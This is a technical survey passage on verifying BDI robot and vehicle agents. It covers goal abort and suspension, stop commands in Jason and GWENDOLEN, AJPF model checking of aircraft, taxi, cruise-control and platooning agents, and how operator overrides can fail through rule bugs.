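Harland and colleagues still consider dropping a goal useful when it has already succeeded, has become irrelevant, or has to give way to an emergency. The emergency case matters most for a robot. In the last column of the table, the robot keeps driving and moving its arm after the operator has told it to stop. This is acceptable if she has changed her mind about the drum, but not if she has just seen somebody step into the robot's path. A robot near people needs a separate command that halts it at once and skips the clean-up, preferably sent by a path outside the deliberating controller, as in the Safe-ROS design.

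### Pausing a goal and taking it up again

If an operator only wants the robot to wait, the agent can suspend the goal. Thangarajah and colleagues' 2008 paper defines suspension in two passes. The agent first marks the goal and everything active beneath it as inactive, so that nothing proceeds while it deals with each part. It then works down from the top, running each plan's suspend-method before suspending that plan's subgoals.

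This is the reverse of the order for abort clean-up, because the parent's method may determine what happens to the parts below it. It can abort a part that is easy to redo or let one run to completion. If the robot is told to wait while it is lowering the drum onto a rack, the parent's method could let the lowering finish, since the drum is safer on the rack than above it.

Agents may also suspend goals on their own initiative, for example when two goals need the same resource or when no plan is currently usable. When a request comes from another agent, Thangarajah and colleagues make the response depend on the sender's authority. Alice has complete authority over her assistant, but on a shared factory floor, the robot's programmers would have to specify whose requests count.

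By default, an agent resumes a suspended goal where it left off, but this is often wrong. Alice's company allows clearance requests only for active work, so her agent withdraws the request when she pauses and has to send it again when she resumes. After a twenty-minute pause, the robot's battery may be low, its storage bay may contain another drum, or a more urgent job may have come in. Thangarajah and colleagues therefore propose giving a suspended goal a reconsideration condition, such as "funding has increased". When the condition becomes true, the agent deliberates about the goal again and may resume it, keep it suspended with a different condition, or abort it.

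If the agent resumes, it works from the top down again. It runs each plan's resume-method if there is one. Otherwise it tests the plan's in-condition, which must hold for as long as the plan runs. If the in-condition is false, the agent aborts that plan and looks for another. The agent does not retest the guard by default, since a guard matters only when the agent chooses the plan. "The bay is reserved for this drum" should therefore be an in-condition. In-conditions also make up for the fact that GWENDOLEN tests guards only once.

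The formal definition in the 2008 paper omits reconsideration conditions, and Harland and colleagues still list them as future work. In their version, a goal resumes only on an explicit signal, which is arguably better for a robot that a person has halted. If the condition were "corridor clear" and the default response were to resume, the robot might start up while the person who halted it is still kneeling beside it. A designer can avoid this by including the operator's release in every reconsideration condition.

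Someone may also abort a suspended goal. The agent then runs the abort clean-up and skips the resume steps. In the published trace for this case, Alice's agent withdraws the clearance request when she suspends the goal and again when she aborts it. Her manager can ignore the second message, but lowering a robot arm that is already down could damage the arm. Clean-up steps should therefore be safe to run twice.

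### What the procedure takes for granted

Harland and colleagues assume that clean-up steps never fail, are never aborted or suspended, and always finish. They concede that this simplifies reality, but defend it as a practical way to prevent an endless series of clean-ups for clean-ups. If a clean-up does fail, the agent stops running it and takes no further action on it. A robot whose gripper jams while lowering the drum would then stand in the corridor, still holding the drum, with no goal that concerns the drum.

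The ban on aborting a clean-up is more troubling. Suppose the operator calls off the delivery and the robot turns towards the set-down spot. She then sees a colleague standing there and orders another stop. The procedure has no provision for a second stop during an abort, so the agent is least responsive to the operator just after she has intervened.

The definition also covers only achievement goals. *An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2014) had already specified abort and suspend for the other common types, including maintenance goals. Maintenance goals need care on a robot, since an order to suspend every goal would also suspend "keep the load level".

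Harland and colleagues tested the procedure with Orpheus, a prototype of about 1,100 lines of Prolog, which they ran on Alice's submission and five variations. In the run with a plain abort, her instruction arrives at step 7. The agent then cleans up in the correct order, withdrawing the clearance request at step 8 and cancelling the paper number at step 9, and the goal is gone by step 11.

The published trace for suspension does not match the specification. In the specification, the top plan has no suspend steps, and the agent should send the clearance request again when it resumes. In the trace, the agent cancels the paper number while suspending, which is the top plan's abort clean-up, and resumes without sending the request. A robot that did this would give up its storage bay during a pause and then carry the drum to it anyway. The mistake may be in the prototype or only in the write-up.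 Harland and colleagues leave proofs of their procedure's properties to future work, so the traces, including this incorrect one, are the main support for it.

### What the programming languages provide

Harland and colleagues compared their design with the BDI languages of the time. GOAL let programmers drop goals but not suspend them. Jason and Jadex could suspend and resume goals, but aborting a goal simply dropped it. Their comparison table lists no clean-up for aborted plans in Jadex, although they also describe a Jadex method that programmers can override to provide it. SPARK, which Morley had helped to develop, was the only one they credited with clean-up steps for aborts, but it could not suspend goals.

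According to Jason's *Releases*, release 3.0 of the language added a condition under which the agent drops a goal. This condition resembles the failure condition in CAN. As of Jason's *version 3.3* (2024), the language also reports changes in a goal's state as events that rules can respond to. For example, the entry for `.resume` in Jason's *Class resume* describes an event that marks a goal as resumed. A programmer could use this event to trigger the checks that Harland and colleagues want before work restarts.

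There is still no built-in abort with its own clean-up. A programmer who wants to call off a delivery can choose between two commands, each with a drawback. The first, `.drop_intention`, only removes the agent's intentions for the goal, according to Jason's *Class drop_intention*. It does no clean-up and may miss a goal the agent has not started on. Lecturers at the University of Liverpool teach that this command clears only intentions, whereas `.drop_desire` also clears events waiting for a plan. If the delivery goal is still queued when the operator's order arrives, `.drop_intention` leaves it there, and the robot may set off a moment later.

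The second command, `.fail_goal`, aborts the goal as if its plan had failed. Jason's *Class fail_goal* specifies that this raises the event `-!g`, where `g` is the goal, and the programmer can attach clean-up steps to that event. However, a real failure raises the same event, and programmers often want a robot to try again after a failure. If a rule responds to a failed delivery by adopting the delivery goal again, an operator's stop sent through `.fail_goal` will also trigger that rule, and the robot will restart for the same reason as in the first drum example. The programmer can prevent this by recording the operator's order as a belief and testing for it in the guard of every retry rule.

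### Actions that take time

An agent can treat sending an e-mail as indivisible with little trouble, but a robot may need to cancel a forty-metre drive partway through. The command that starts the drive therefore has to return immediately, as in PRS, and another part of the system must track the drive and be able to cancel it.

Dennis and Fisher, in *Actions with Durations and Failures in BDI Languages*, had met this problem in a simulated spacecraft that explored asteroids under the control of a GWENDOLEN agent. One action started the spacecraft along a path, and the intention then waited until it was in position, so the agent could deal with a broken thruster in the meantime. If the manoeuvre became impossible, separate plans had to detect this, drop the goal and send abort messages to the control systems, but nothing in the program linked those plans to the action they were supposed to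 cancel.

One solution gives each long action three conditions: one for success, one for failure, and one for when the action is still running but needs to be aborted. Starting the action suspends the goal, and the agent then watches for these conditions.

- On success, the plan continues with its next step.
- On failure, the agent discards the plan and reconsiders the goal.
- If the abort condition comes true, the agent replaces the plan with two steps, which are to cancel the action and then to fail.

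Dennis and Fisher give the example of a wheeled robot that has to drive one unit forward, from (0, 1) to (0, 2). Its abort condition is that the motors are on and the robot is getting farther from its target. Damage makes the robot drive in a curve. At (0.5, 1.5) it is about 0.71 from the target, and at the next reading, (0.6, 1.6), it is about 0.72 away. The agent therefore runs the cancelling action, which switches off the motors. The plan fails, but the agent keeps the goal and works out a new way to reach (0, 2).

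Cancelling the drive leaves the goal in place, so the robot will soon move again. This is right for a robot that has strayed off course but wrong for an operator's stop. Dennis and Fisher mention an optional rule that aborts the whole goal once the agent has cancelled the action, and a stop order needs that rule or an equivalent. Their method stops the wheels in the middle of a drive, and the abort procedure then ensures that the agent does not start them again.

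Cancelling can also fail. In a second version of the example, the agent allows half a second for the motors to stop. It cancels the drive at time 5.6, and if the motors are still on after 6.1, it records that the cancelling action has failed and puts the goal back under consideration. The agent's belief is then correct, but the robot is still moving and the agent has no other way in the example to cut the power. Dennis and Fisher had not yet implemented the scheme when they described it, so they worked the example out by hand.

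### What a stop command needs in order to work

A stop command that goes through the agent takes effect only if five conditions hold.

1. **The agent perceives the order as an order.** The layer below must pass it up as a percept of its own, such as "operator stop", and not as a failed action.
2. **The agent selects the event in time.** The bound for PRS covers only how soon the agent notices an event. Harland and colleagues give aborting precedence over ordinary steps, but this helps only after some rule has turned the operator's order into a mark on the right goal.
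3. **A rule matches the event, and its guard is true.** Without a matching rule, a GWENDOLEN agent carries on with what it was doing, and a guard that is too narrow has the same effect. Teachers at Mines Saint-Étienne use a toy Jason agent that keeps printing a greeting until it stops believing that a certain person is happy. The guard on the rule that ends the greeting requires the person to be the agent itself. If the news concerns anyone else, the greeting continues.
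4. **No action holds up the reasoning cycle.** Drives and other long actions have to run in the background.
5. **The clean-up comes to an end.** Harland and colleagues assume this, so the programmer has to ensure it.

Suppose the robot with the drum needs half a second to notice the order, 8 seconds to finish its current drive command, 25 seconds to reach a set-down spot and lower the drum, and 6 seconds to close the door. These figures are invented but plausible for a slow machine with a heavy load. The abort takes about 40 seconds, and at half a metre per second the robot covers about 4 metres before it begins to clean up. If the agent can cancel the drive within half a second, the total falls to 32 seconds, most of which the robot spends on the cleanup.

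None of the five conditions concerns the agent's willingness to stop, because a classical BDI agent simply matches events to rules and runs what it finds. It has no step for comparing a future in which it delivers the drum with one in which an operator prevents it, or for concluding that obeying would be bad for its goals. If it does not stop when ordered to, the likely reasons are a missing rule, a false guard or another rule that came first, and a programmer can look for these in the code.

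Thangarajah and colleagues suggest in the 2007 paper that an agent might consider the cost of aborting a task, and be more committed to the task when that cost is high. In the 2008 paper they add two more factors, the effort already spent and the likelihood of success. Weighing these factors is sensible when the agent is choosing between its own goals. But if the same calculation applied to an operator's order to stop, the robot would be hardest to stop when it had nearly finished, so such orders should bypass it.

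An agent can also disobey an abort even when no single rule is wrong. Suppose the drum robot has a tidying rule that adopts a delivery goal whenever the robot perceives a drum outside a storage bay. The operator aborts the delivery, and the robot correctly sets the drum down in the corridor and drops the goal. Its camera then detects the drum in the corridor, which makes the tidying rule's guard true, so the agent adopts the delivery goal again and picks the drum up. To prevent this, the clean-up must also record that the operator called off this drum's delivery, and the tidying rule's guard must check for that record.

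## Model checking an agent's decisions: aircraft and road vehicles

A programmer who reads the drum robot's rules one at a time can easily miss the conflict between the stop order and the tidying rule, and a tester will find it only by aborting a delivery and watching what the robot does next. AJPF, the model checker for GWENDOLEN programs, searches for such faults by running the agent through every sequence of percepts that the engineer allows. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes the method.

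### How AJPF explores a program

AJPF inherits a modified virtual machine from Java PathFinder. This machine can save a program's state at a choice, follow one option, and return later to follow another, whereas an ordinary virtual machine runs the program forwards once. GWENDOLEN's interpreter is itself a Java program, so AJPF can run the agent's own plan rules on this machine.

1. An engineer replaces the robot and its surroundings with a short Java program that supplies percepts. The code that translates sensor data for the agent shows which percepts to include.
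2. Whenever the agent acts, this stand-in picks a new set of percepts at random. AJPF treats the pick as a choice and eventually follows every option.
3. The agent runs one complete pass of its reasoning cycle, and AJPF then tests the property.
4. If the resulting state matches an earlier one, AJPF has already explored what follows. It leaves that branch and returns to the latest choice with an untried option.
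5. The search ends when no options remain, which proves the property for this program and these percepts, or when a run violates the property. AJPF then outputs that run as a counterexample.

An agent with four yes-or-no percepts can receive any of 16 combinations after each action, so five actions allow about a million histories. Step 4 keeps the search manageable because many histories lead to the same state. It works only if the state contains nothing irrelevant. A counter of reasoning steps, for example, would make every state look new, so the programmer must tell AJPF to ignore such counters.

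To check a property containing "eventually", AJPF has to examine whole runs of the agent, not just individual states. It translates the negation of the property into a Büchi automaton, a state machine that follows the agent's run and accepts runs that violate the property. For example, a robot violates "eventually at waypoint 2" if it never gets there. In a program with finitely many states, the robot must then either stop somewhere else or repeat a loop forever, and AJPF searches for such a run.

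Model checking can still miss some faults. In *Practical Verification*, Dennis and colleagues assume that actions take time but reasoning doesn't, so percepts change only when the agent acts. Their search would miss a fault that occurs only if a percept arrives between two internal steps, such as adopting a goal and looking up a rule for it. AJPF also tests properties only at the end of a pass, so it doesn't detect a belief that the agent gains and loses within a single pass.

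### The property language

AJPF's properties combine temporal logic with five operators that refer to the agent or its surroundings.

| Operator | True when |
|---|---|
| B *f* | The agent believes *f* |
| G *f* | The agent has the goal *f* |
| I *f* | The agent has the goal *f* and has selected a plan for it |
| A *f* | The latest action to change the environment was the agent's action *f* |
| P *f* | The percept *f* holds in the simulated environment |

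In AJPF, engineers can combine statements about an agent's beliefs using "not", "or", "always" and "eventually", but they cannot nest one belief statement inside another, so they cannot express what one agent believes about another's beliefs.

Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot that lifts rubble off earthquake survivors. One property they verified is

B human(*x*, *y*) → ◇( I free(human) ∨ B free(human) )

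In words, if the robot believes that there is a person at position (*x*, *y*), then eventually it either intends to free the person or believes that the person is free. They could not prove that the robot eventually believes the person is free, because it keeps lifting until its sensors report that the rubble has gone, which may never happen. The intention operator lets them prove that the robot will at least try to free the person.

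### Three Rules of the Air

Aviation authorities certify an aircraft and license its pilot separately. If software makes the pilot's decisions, the manufacturer has to show that those decisions are safe too. Pilots must obey the Rules of the Air, so Webster, Fisher and colleagues check an agent against the same rules in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. They chose three rules from the British version, which runs to about 15,000 words. These three were clear enough to translate into logic, and the selection left out rules that specify heights or distances.

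| Rule | Translation |
|---|---|
| Aircraft approaching each other head-on must each turn right | □( approaching → direction = right ) |
| Near an aerodrome, make all turns to the left unless told otherwise | □( (changing heading ∧ ¬approaching ∧ near aerodrome ∧ ¬told otherwise) → ¬(direction = right) ) |
| Do not taxi without permission | □( taxiing → has clearance ) |

If another aircraft approaches head-on near an aerodrome, the head-on rule requires a right turn and the aerodrome rule a left one. Webster and colleagues resolve the conflict when they translate the aerodrome rule into a formula, by applying it only when nothing is approaching. This is sensible, but the exception does not appear in the rule as they quote it. The proof covers only the formula, so a regulator who relies on the proof also has to accept the translation.

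They first wrote a simple model for Spin, a widely used model checker, and it satisfied all three formulas. They then wrote a GWENDOLEN agent with 44 plan rules, which can also take account of what it believes other aircraft intend, and checked it with AJPF. Many rules of the form "in situation X, do Y" have an unwritten exception for cases where Y would be dangerous. Recognising those cases takes judgement, which pilots call airmanship. Belief operators let an engineer write the exception as "unless the agent believes that Y is likely to cause a serious problem" and check the rule with the exception included.

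Webster, Cameron and colleagues extended the work to 23 properties in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*. Fifteen of these were airmanship requirements derived from interviews with experts. One property was false for a version of the agent, so they traced the error, corrected the program and checked it again.

Webster and colleagues also verified that the aircraft always stays at least 500 feet from an intruder. Yes-or-no percepts can't express a distance, so this proof needed a model of the environment that included positions and times. The result is closer to what a regulator wants to know, but it holds only if the model resembles real airspace. They used flight simulation to assess whether it did.

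Their proofs do not cover human override. They assume that a remote pilot can take control at any moment, but the verified system does not include a pilot. The agent also polls its subsystems one at a time, to avoid a flood of messages and limit the number of states. A pilot's command sent through the agent might have to wait its turn, so a takeover would need its own route to the flight controls.

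### A taxi that chooses what to hit

*A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues, 2017) describes a GWENDOLEN agent that controls a simulated taxi on a square grid. The agent collects passengers, steers around fixed obstacles and records dead ends. If a collision is unavoidable, it should hit whatever will damage the taxi least.

They checked that last behaviour on one layout, with a single ride and obstacles on three sides of the taxi's starting square. Each obstacle can have a low, moderate or high damage level. The property is that if a low-damage obstacle is available, the taxi eventually adopts the goal of colliding with one, and if no low-damage obstacle is available but a moderate-damage one is, it eventually adopts the goal of colliding with a moderate-damage one. AJPF verified this after exploring 25,465 states, with a maximum search depth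 of 444.

Three obstacles, each with one of three damage levels, give 27 combinations. The property applies to 26 of them. In the other, every obstacle is high-damage, so any choice is acceptable. The search therefore covers the classifications thoroughly, but only for one layout. Placing the obstacles elsewhere would require another run.

The formula is also weaker than Fernandes and colleagues' description of it, in which the taxi moves towards the least damaging obstacle. It requires only that the agent eventually adopts that goal, so the taxi could head for a worse obstacle first. A more serious problem is that the levels measure damage to the vehicle. The obstacles in this study are all static and include no people, but a pedestrian would do less damage to a car than a wall would. If a developer reused the rule on a real street, AJPF could verify that the car always chose to hit a pedestrian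 rather than a wall.

### A cruise control that the driver can override

The third case in *Practical Verification* is a car that tries to reach the speed limit without getting too close to the car in front. Dennis and colleagues implement the driver's override as conditions in the guards of ordinary plan rules. The rules relevant to the override are given below in words.

| Triggering event | Guard | Body |
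|---|---|---|
| New goal: be at the speed limit | "Safe" holds and the driver is pressing neither pedal | Accelerate; wait |
| New goal: be at the speed limit | The condition above does not hold | Wait until it does |
| "Safe" stops holding | The driver is not braking | Brake |
| Driver presses the accelerator | "Safe" holds and the driver is not braking | Accelerate |
| Driver presses the brake | The driver is braking | Brake |

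The two pedals have different authority. The agent passes on an order to brake whatever else it believes, but passes on an order to accelerate only if it believes the gap is safe. The property they verified is

□( A accelerate → B safe )

The checked property is that whenever the car accelerates, the agent believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. Both rules that make the car accelerate require this belief, so the driver can't override the requirement by pressing the pedal. Dennis and colleagues report that the check took about seven minutes and covered 7,127 states. Checking a version that also changes lanes, but only if the agent believes that side is safe, took 23 minutes and covered 8,366 states. AJPF included the case in which the driver brakes and accelerates at the same time, which could result from a faulty pedal sensor.

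The property limits what the driver can make the car do, but it does not establish that the car obeys the driver. That would need a property such as "if the driver brakes, the agent eventually brakes", □(B driver brakes → ◇ A brake). It is easy to check by hand that the agent at least never orders acceleration while it believes the driver is braking, because both rules that accelerate require that the driver is not braking, and the agent tests this guard in the same pass as it issues the command.

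Handing control back is less satisfactory. Suppose the driver is already braking when the gap becomes unsafe. The agent drops the event for losing "safe", because the guard on the matching rule requires that she is not braking. She then lifts her foot while the gap is still too small. No rule responds to the release of the brake, and "safe" is already false, so its loss cannot trigger a rule again. If braking ends when she releases the pedal, the car rolls on too close to the one in front and the agent does nothing. If braking continues, the car is overriding her input. The verified property holds in both cases, since the car is not accelerating.

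The accelerator has a similar fault. If the driver presses it while the gap is unsafe, the agent drops the order. When the gap becomes safe, the agent still does not accelerate, because her foot is on the pedal and no new event has occurred. It accelerates only when she lifts her foot. Both faults would be easy to fix with another rule, but AJPF reports only violations of properties that somebody has written down.

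### What the agent believes and what is true

These proofs mostly show that an agent never chooses what it believes to be unsafe, and Dennis and colleagues defend that as the right aim. They argue that the agent often replaces a human operator supervising a control system that engineers already trust, so the remaining task is to show that the agent would decide as a good operator would, given the same readings. They also argue that a proof about the whole world has to include a model of the world, and that the people who rely on the proof may never see the assumptions deep in that model's code.

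The exact form of a belief property matters. Dennis and colleagues write the general safety requirement as □B¬bad, "the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening", but explain it as the agent never believing that something bad is happening, which would be □¬B bad. The second property is weaker. An agent whose sensor has failed may have no belief either way, and would then satisfy it without knowing what is in front of it.

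The cruise control avoids this problem because it needs the positive belief "safe" before it accelerates. If the sensor fails and the lower-level software withdraws the percept, the car is not allowed to accelerate, and the loss of "safe" normally makes it brake. An agent that waits for the percept "too close" before braking would keep going. Designers should therefore choose percepts whose absence makes the machine stop.

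A more serious objection is that the agent's beliefs may be false. If the agent believes "safe" when the gap is two metres, the car can crash even though the proof holds. Dennis and colleagues reply that engineers can check sensing and control separately and then combine the results. For the car, the combined argument would cover sensing, the agent's decisions and control.

1. The agent accelerates only when it believes "safe". AJPF proves this.
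2. When the agent believes "safe", the gap satisfies a certain formula. Someone has to establish this for the sensors and the software that reads them.
3. A car that accelerates only when the gap satisfies the formula, and otherwise brakes in time, does not hit the car in front. Loos and colleagues had proved this with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that move continuously.

Dennis and colleagues assume the second link. Their own paper shows how easily it could break. Let *x* and *v* be position and speed, with *f* for the following car and *l* for the leader. *A* is the greatest acceleration, *b* the least braking the follower can count on, *B* the hardest braking possible, and ε the longest reaction time. The paper defines "safe" as

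*x_f* + *v_f*²/2*b* + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*A*ε²/2) < *x_l* + *v_l*²/2*B*

The right-hand side is where the leader stops if it brakes as hard as possible. The left-hand side should be where the follower stops in the worst case, which is easy to work out. The follower accelerates at *A* for a time ε, covering *v_f*ε + *A*ε²/2 and reaching a speed of *v_f* + *A*ε. It then brakes at *b*, covering another (*v_f* + *A*ε)²/2*b*. Adding these to *x_f* gives

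*x_f* + *v_f*²/2*b* + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*A*ε²/2 + ε*v_f*)

The printed formula lacks the term ε*v_f*, which is the distance the car covers at its present speed before it reacts. For two cars at 30 metres per second, with *A* = 2, *b* = *B* = 6 and a reaction time of one second, the gap must exceed 1.3 metres under the printed formula and 41 metres under the full one.

This is probably a copying error, since a proof that the cars never collide could not have succeeded with the shorter formula. The code that Dennis and colleagues tested may well be correct, but AJPF would have returned the same result either way, because "safe" is just a percept that the stand-in environment switches on and off.

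The argument also depends on the car braking within ε once the gap becomes unsafe. The verified property covers only acceleration. AJPF can't prove that anything happens by a deadline because it has no clock, so research on vehicle platoons pairs it with a timed model to verify timing. Work on an inspection rover states the links between modules explicitly as contracts.

Splitting the problem is still worthwhile, because each part gets a suitable method and an investigator can tell which part failed. However, it doesn't make the hardest part easier. Dennis and colleagues accept that probably nobody can guarantee correct sensor data, and suggest working with probabilities. A future result might be that if the sensors are right 98 per cent of the time and actions succeed 98 per cent of the time, the agent avoids believing it is in a bad state 97 per cent of the time. These figures are illustrative,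 and a regulator might find 97 per cent alarmingly low.

### Why "eventually" needs assumptions

An agent can refrain from acting whatever the world does, but it can't reach a goal without some cooperation. Dennis and colleagues show this with a robot that searches a grid of nine squares for a buried person. AJPF proves that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot actually finds the person, they add three assumptions:

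- the robot believes it sees the person exactly when they are in the same square;
- the robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is;
- the person stays still.

An automatic theorem prover then derives the result. The proof fails without the last assumption, because the person might keep moving and never be in the same square as the robot.

Their satellite example is closer to a real application. A satellite in low Earth orbit is in view of a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so it has to handle many problems alone. The agent moves the satellite to its place in a formation and switches fuel lines if a thruster breaks. Dennis and colleagues assume that the agent eventually receives any route it requests, and that when it follows a route it eventually believes it has arrived.

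| What can go wrong | What the agent eventually believes | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | It is holding its position | 33 | 10 seconds |
| One particular thruster may break, but changing the fuel line always repairs it | It is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| Any of the three thrusters may break | It is holding its position, or a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |

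They wanted to extend the middle result to all three thrusters, but the automaton for the longer property became too large to build in a reasonable time. The first row is nearly trivial, since the agent succeeds if everything it tries succeeds. But the assumptions are part of the theorem, so an engineer who knows that routes sometimes fail can see immediately that it doesn't apply.

### Properties that hold for the wrong reason

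An "if-then" property is true whenever its "if" part is false, which logicians call vacuous truth. An aircraft that never leaves its parking place does not taxi without clearance, meet anyone head-on or turn the wrong way near an aerodrome, so it satisfies all three of Webster and colleagues' formulas. A spelling mistake could keep an aircraft parked in this way. If the agent waits for the percept `taxi_clearance` but the environment supplies `taxiClearance`, the agent will wait forever and AJPF will report that it obeys the rules.

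The remedy is to have AJPF try to prove something that should be false, such as "the aircraft never taxis". The attempt should fail and produce a counterexample, a run in which the aircraft does taxi. If it succeeds, the original property held only because its "if" part was never true. Every "if-then" property needs this check on its "if" part.

Assumptions can also make a result vacuous. If the stand-in environment in the satellite proof never supplied the percept that the satellite is close to its position, every run in which the satellite followed a route would violate the assumption that routes succeed. The theorem would then be true of all those runs, even if the agent did everything else wrong. Dennis and colleagues did supply the percept, and they list the percepts used for each satellite result, so readers can check.

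### Whether testing would be enough

Model checking takes effort, so a developer may prefer to run many tests. In 2014, Michael Winikoff and Stephen Cranefield examined whether tests could cover what a BDI program might do. They calculated the number of possible runs from the structure of a program's goals and plans, and found that failure handling increased it much more than they had expected.

In a small invented program, each goal has two plans, which the agent may try in either order. Each plan has two steps, which are subgoals at the upper levels and actions at the bottom. If nothing can fail, a goal can be achieved in 2*n*² ways, where *n* is the number of ways to achieve each subgoal.

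Now suppose any action can fail, and the agent tries the other plan if its first one fails. If each step can succeed in *s* ways and fail in *f* ways, a two-step plan can succeed in *S* = *s*² ways and fail in *F* = *f* + *sf* ways, at its first step or its second. The agent can then achieve the goal in 2*S* + 2*FS* ways, with the first plan or with the second after the first fails, and can fail to achieve it in 2*F*² ways.

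| Levels of goals | Plan rules | Runs if nothing fails | Runs if actions can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 10,376 |
| 3 | 42 | 128 | About 2 × 10¹⁵ |

The largest of these programs has about as many plan rules as Webster and colleagues' aircraft agent. Running every case would take about 70 years at a million tests per second. BDI agents are hard to test because they try another plan when one fails, which also makes them robust.

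Nobody tests every possible run of a program. Winikoff later considered a weaker standard, in which tests must cover every link in the program's structure at least once, and found that it takes far fewer tests. But the drum robot could pass such a suite, because one test could exercise the abort and another the tidying rule, and the fault appears only when one follows the other.

Many of the 2 × 10¹⁵ runs pass through the same states, so a model checker does not have to follow every run in full. AJPF explores what follows from each state only once. This saves less work if the agent's beliefs record its history, because runs that would otherwise reach the same state then remain distinct.

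The satellite agent allows a direct comparison between testing and model checking, because its developers wrote and tested it before anyone planned to verify it. They had used a "gremlin" program to insert hardware faults in simulation and pushed the physical test satellites off course by hand. AJPF still found cases the agent could not handle. In one, a thruster broke after the agent had already aborted its manoeuvre. In another, a thruster that the agent had repaired was reported broken again. Dennis and colleagues added plan rules for these cases.

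However, the tests with hand-pushed satellites checked whether the sensors, translation software and thrusters work together, which AJPF does not check. A developer therefore needs both methods, because model checking is better at finding unlikely sequences of events and physical tests are better for checking whether the percepts are right.

### Speed, and a different approach from Glasgow

AJPF is slow because each of its states involves running a great deal of Java code. Dennis and colleagues compared it with earlier work on two simulated robots that collect and burn rubbish on a grid of 25 squares. AJPF took 9 hours to check one property over 23,655 states, while Spin had checked the same property on a translated version of the program in 65 seconds, over 333,413 states. These figures are old, and Dennis and colleagues later tried using AJPF only to generate the states and exporting them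 to faster checkers. The number of states also grew exponentially as they added agents, which faster hardware does little to offset.

Researchers at the University of Glasgow, including Blair Archibald, Muffy Calder, Michele Sevegnani and Mengwei Xu, check a model of how the agent executes instead of running its code. They translate an agent written in CAN, the abstract BDI language, into a bigraph, a mathematical structure that records how items are nested and linked. The agent's beliefs, goals and intentions become nested items, and each of CAN's execution rules becomes a rule for rewriting the bigraph. A tool applies these rules in every possible way to produce all the states the agent can reach, and a standard model checker examines them.

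The translation covers CAN's failure recovery and its concurrent goals. For example, the model includes branches in which a drone's first plan for returning to base fails and the drone tries another. The Glasgow group demonstrated the method in a small case study of drones and later extended it to environments that change while the agent is running.

They also proved that their translation follows CAN's definition exactly. Dennis and colleagues had not proved the equivalent for AJPF's interpreters, which they considered a substantial task. However, because a robot does not run a bigraph, its developers have to write the agent in a practical language, and that program may differ from the CAN model. AJPF checks the program as its interpreter runs it, including any mistakes in the interpreter, so the result applies to the robot as long as the robot uses the same interpreter.

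## Vehicle platoons: deadlines and handing control back to a driver

A platoon is a line of vehicles travelling close together, with a person driving the first one and software driving the rest. The short gaps save fuel and road space but create two problems that the cruise control did not have. The vehicles must complete joint manoeuvres on time, and AJPF alone can't check that they do. Also, a driver who wants to take back control may be too close to the vehicle in front to do so safely.

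*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) describes a platoon in which a GWENDOLEN agent in each follower decides when to join or leave and which automatic controls to switch on. Feedback controllers written in MATLAB adjust the speed and steering, and a second agent turns their data into percepts. An agent in the lead vehicle answers the followers' requests by radio.

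The verified code also ran in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, and on outdoor rovers. The University of Liverpool's *Real Hardware Testing of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2017) describes the rover test, in which a third rover joined a platoon of two. The test covered only joining, and the rovers carried no drivers, so it provides no evidence about handing control back to a person.

### Joining, one guard at a time

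Suppose a driver wants to join the platoon in front of a vehicle called X.

1. Her agent asks the leader for that position.
2. If the platoon is below its maximum length, the leader orders X to make room. X opens a gap of about 17 metres and reports this, and the leader sends the joining vehicle its agreement.
3. The driver steers into the gap by hand.
4. The agent switches on automatic speed control, and the vehicle approaches the one in front.
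5. When it is less than 20 metres behind, the agent switches on automatic steering and tells the leader.
6. The leader orders X to close up to about 5 metres, and confirms the joining once X has done so.

The 20-metre threshold matters mainly for a vehicle joining at the rear, because anything inside a 17-metre gap is already closer than that.

The agent does all of this to achieve a single goal, joining the platoon. *Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), the fuller journal version, lists six plan rules triggered by that goal. Their guards determine which rule the agent can use at each stage. The last five also require the leader's agreement.

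| What the agent believes | What it does |
|---|---|
| It has no agreement from the leader | Sets speed and steering to manual; sends a request; waits for agreement |
| The vehicle has not changed lane | Sets speed and steering to manual; starts the lane change; waits until it is complete |
| Lane changed, both controls manual, not yet close | Sets speed to automatic; waits until close |
| Lane changed, speed automatic, steering manual, close | Sets steering to automatic |
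| Lane changed, both controls manual, close | Sets both to automatic |
| Lane changed, both controls automatic, close | Tells the leader; waits for confirmation; records that it has joined |

After finishing each rule, the agent runs another whose guard now holds, until it believes that it has joined the platoon. Only the guards enforce the order. For example, the agent can't automate the steering too early, because both rules for doing so require the belief that the vehicle is close.

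If the leader revokes its agreement partway through, the first rule applies again, so the agent returns the controls to manual and sends a new request. However, GWENDOLEN tests a rule's guard only when it adopts the rule. So if the agreement ends while the agent is waiting under the third rule, under the published rules the agent does not respond until the vehicle is within 20 metres of the one in front. The agent then gives the driver control of the speed at once, without opening the gap first.

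### Why the driver has to wait

A driver can ask to leave the platoon at any time. This is an override, since a person is taking over from the software, but the agent does not obey it immediately. It asks the leader for permission, increases the distance to the vehicle in front, and only then switches speed and steering to manual. The driver changes lane, and the agent reports to the leader that the vehicle has left. Kamali and colleagues state two requirements:

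- Except in an emergency, a vehicle must not leave without the leader's authorisation.
- An authorised vehicle must keep its automatic controls on until it has reached the maximum spacing the platoon allows.

The delay protects the driver from having to manage a gap that is too short for a human. At 80 kilometres per hour, a vehicle covers 5 metres in less than a quarter of a second. The table is based on both vehicles starting at that speed.

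| Gap | Slowest reaction that avoids a collision if both vehicles brake equally hard to a standstill | Time to impact if the front vehicle brakes gently (2 m/s²) and the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 metres | 0.2 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| 10 metres | 0.5 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| 20 metres | 0.9 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| 60 metres | 2.7 seconds | 7.7 seconds |

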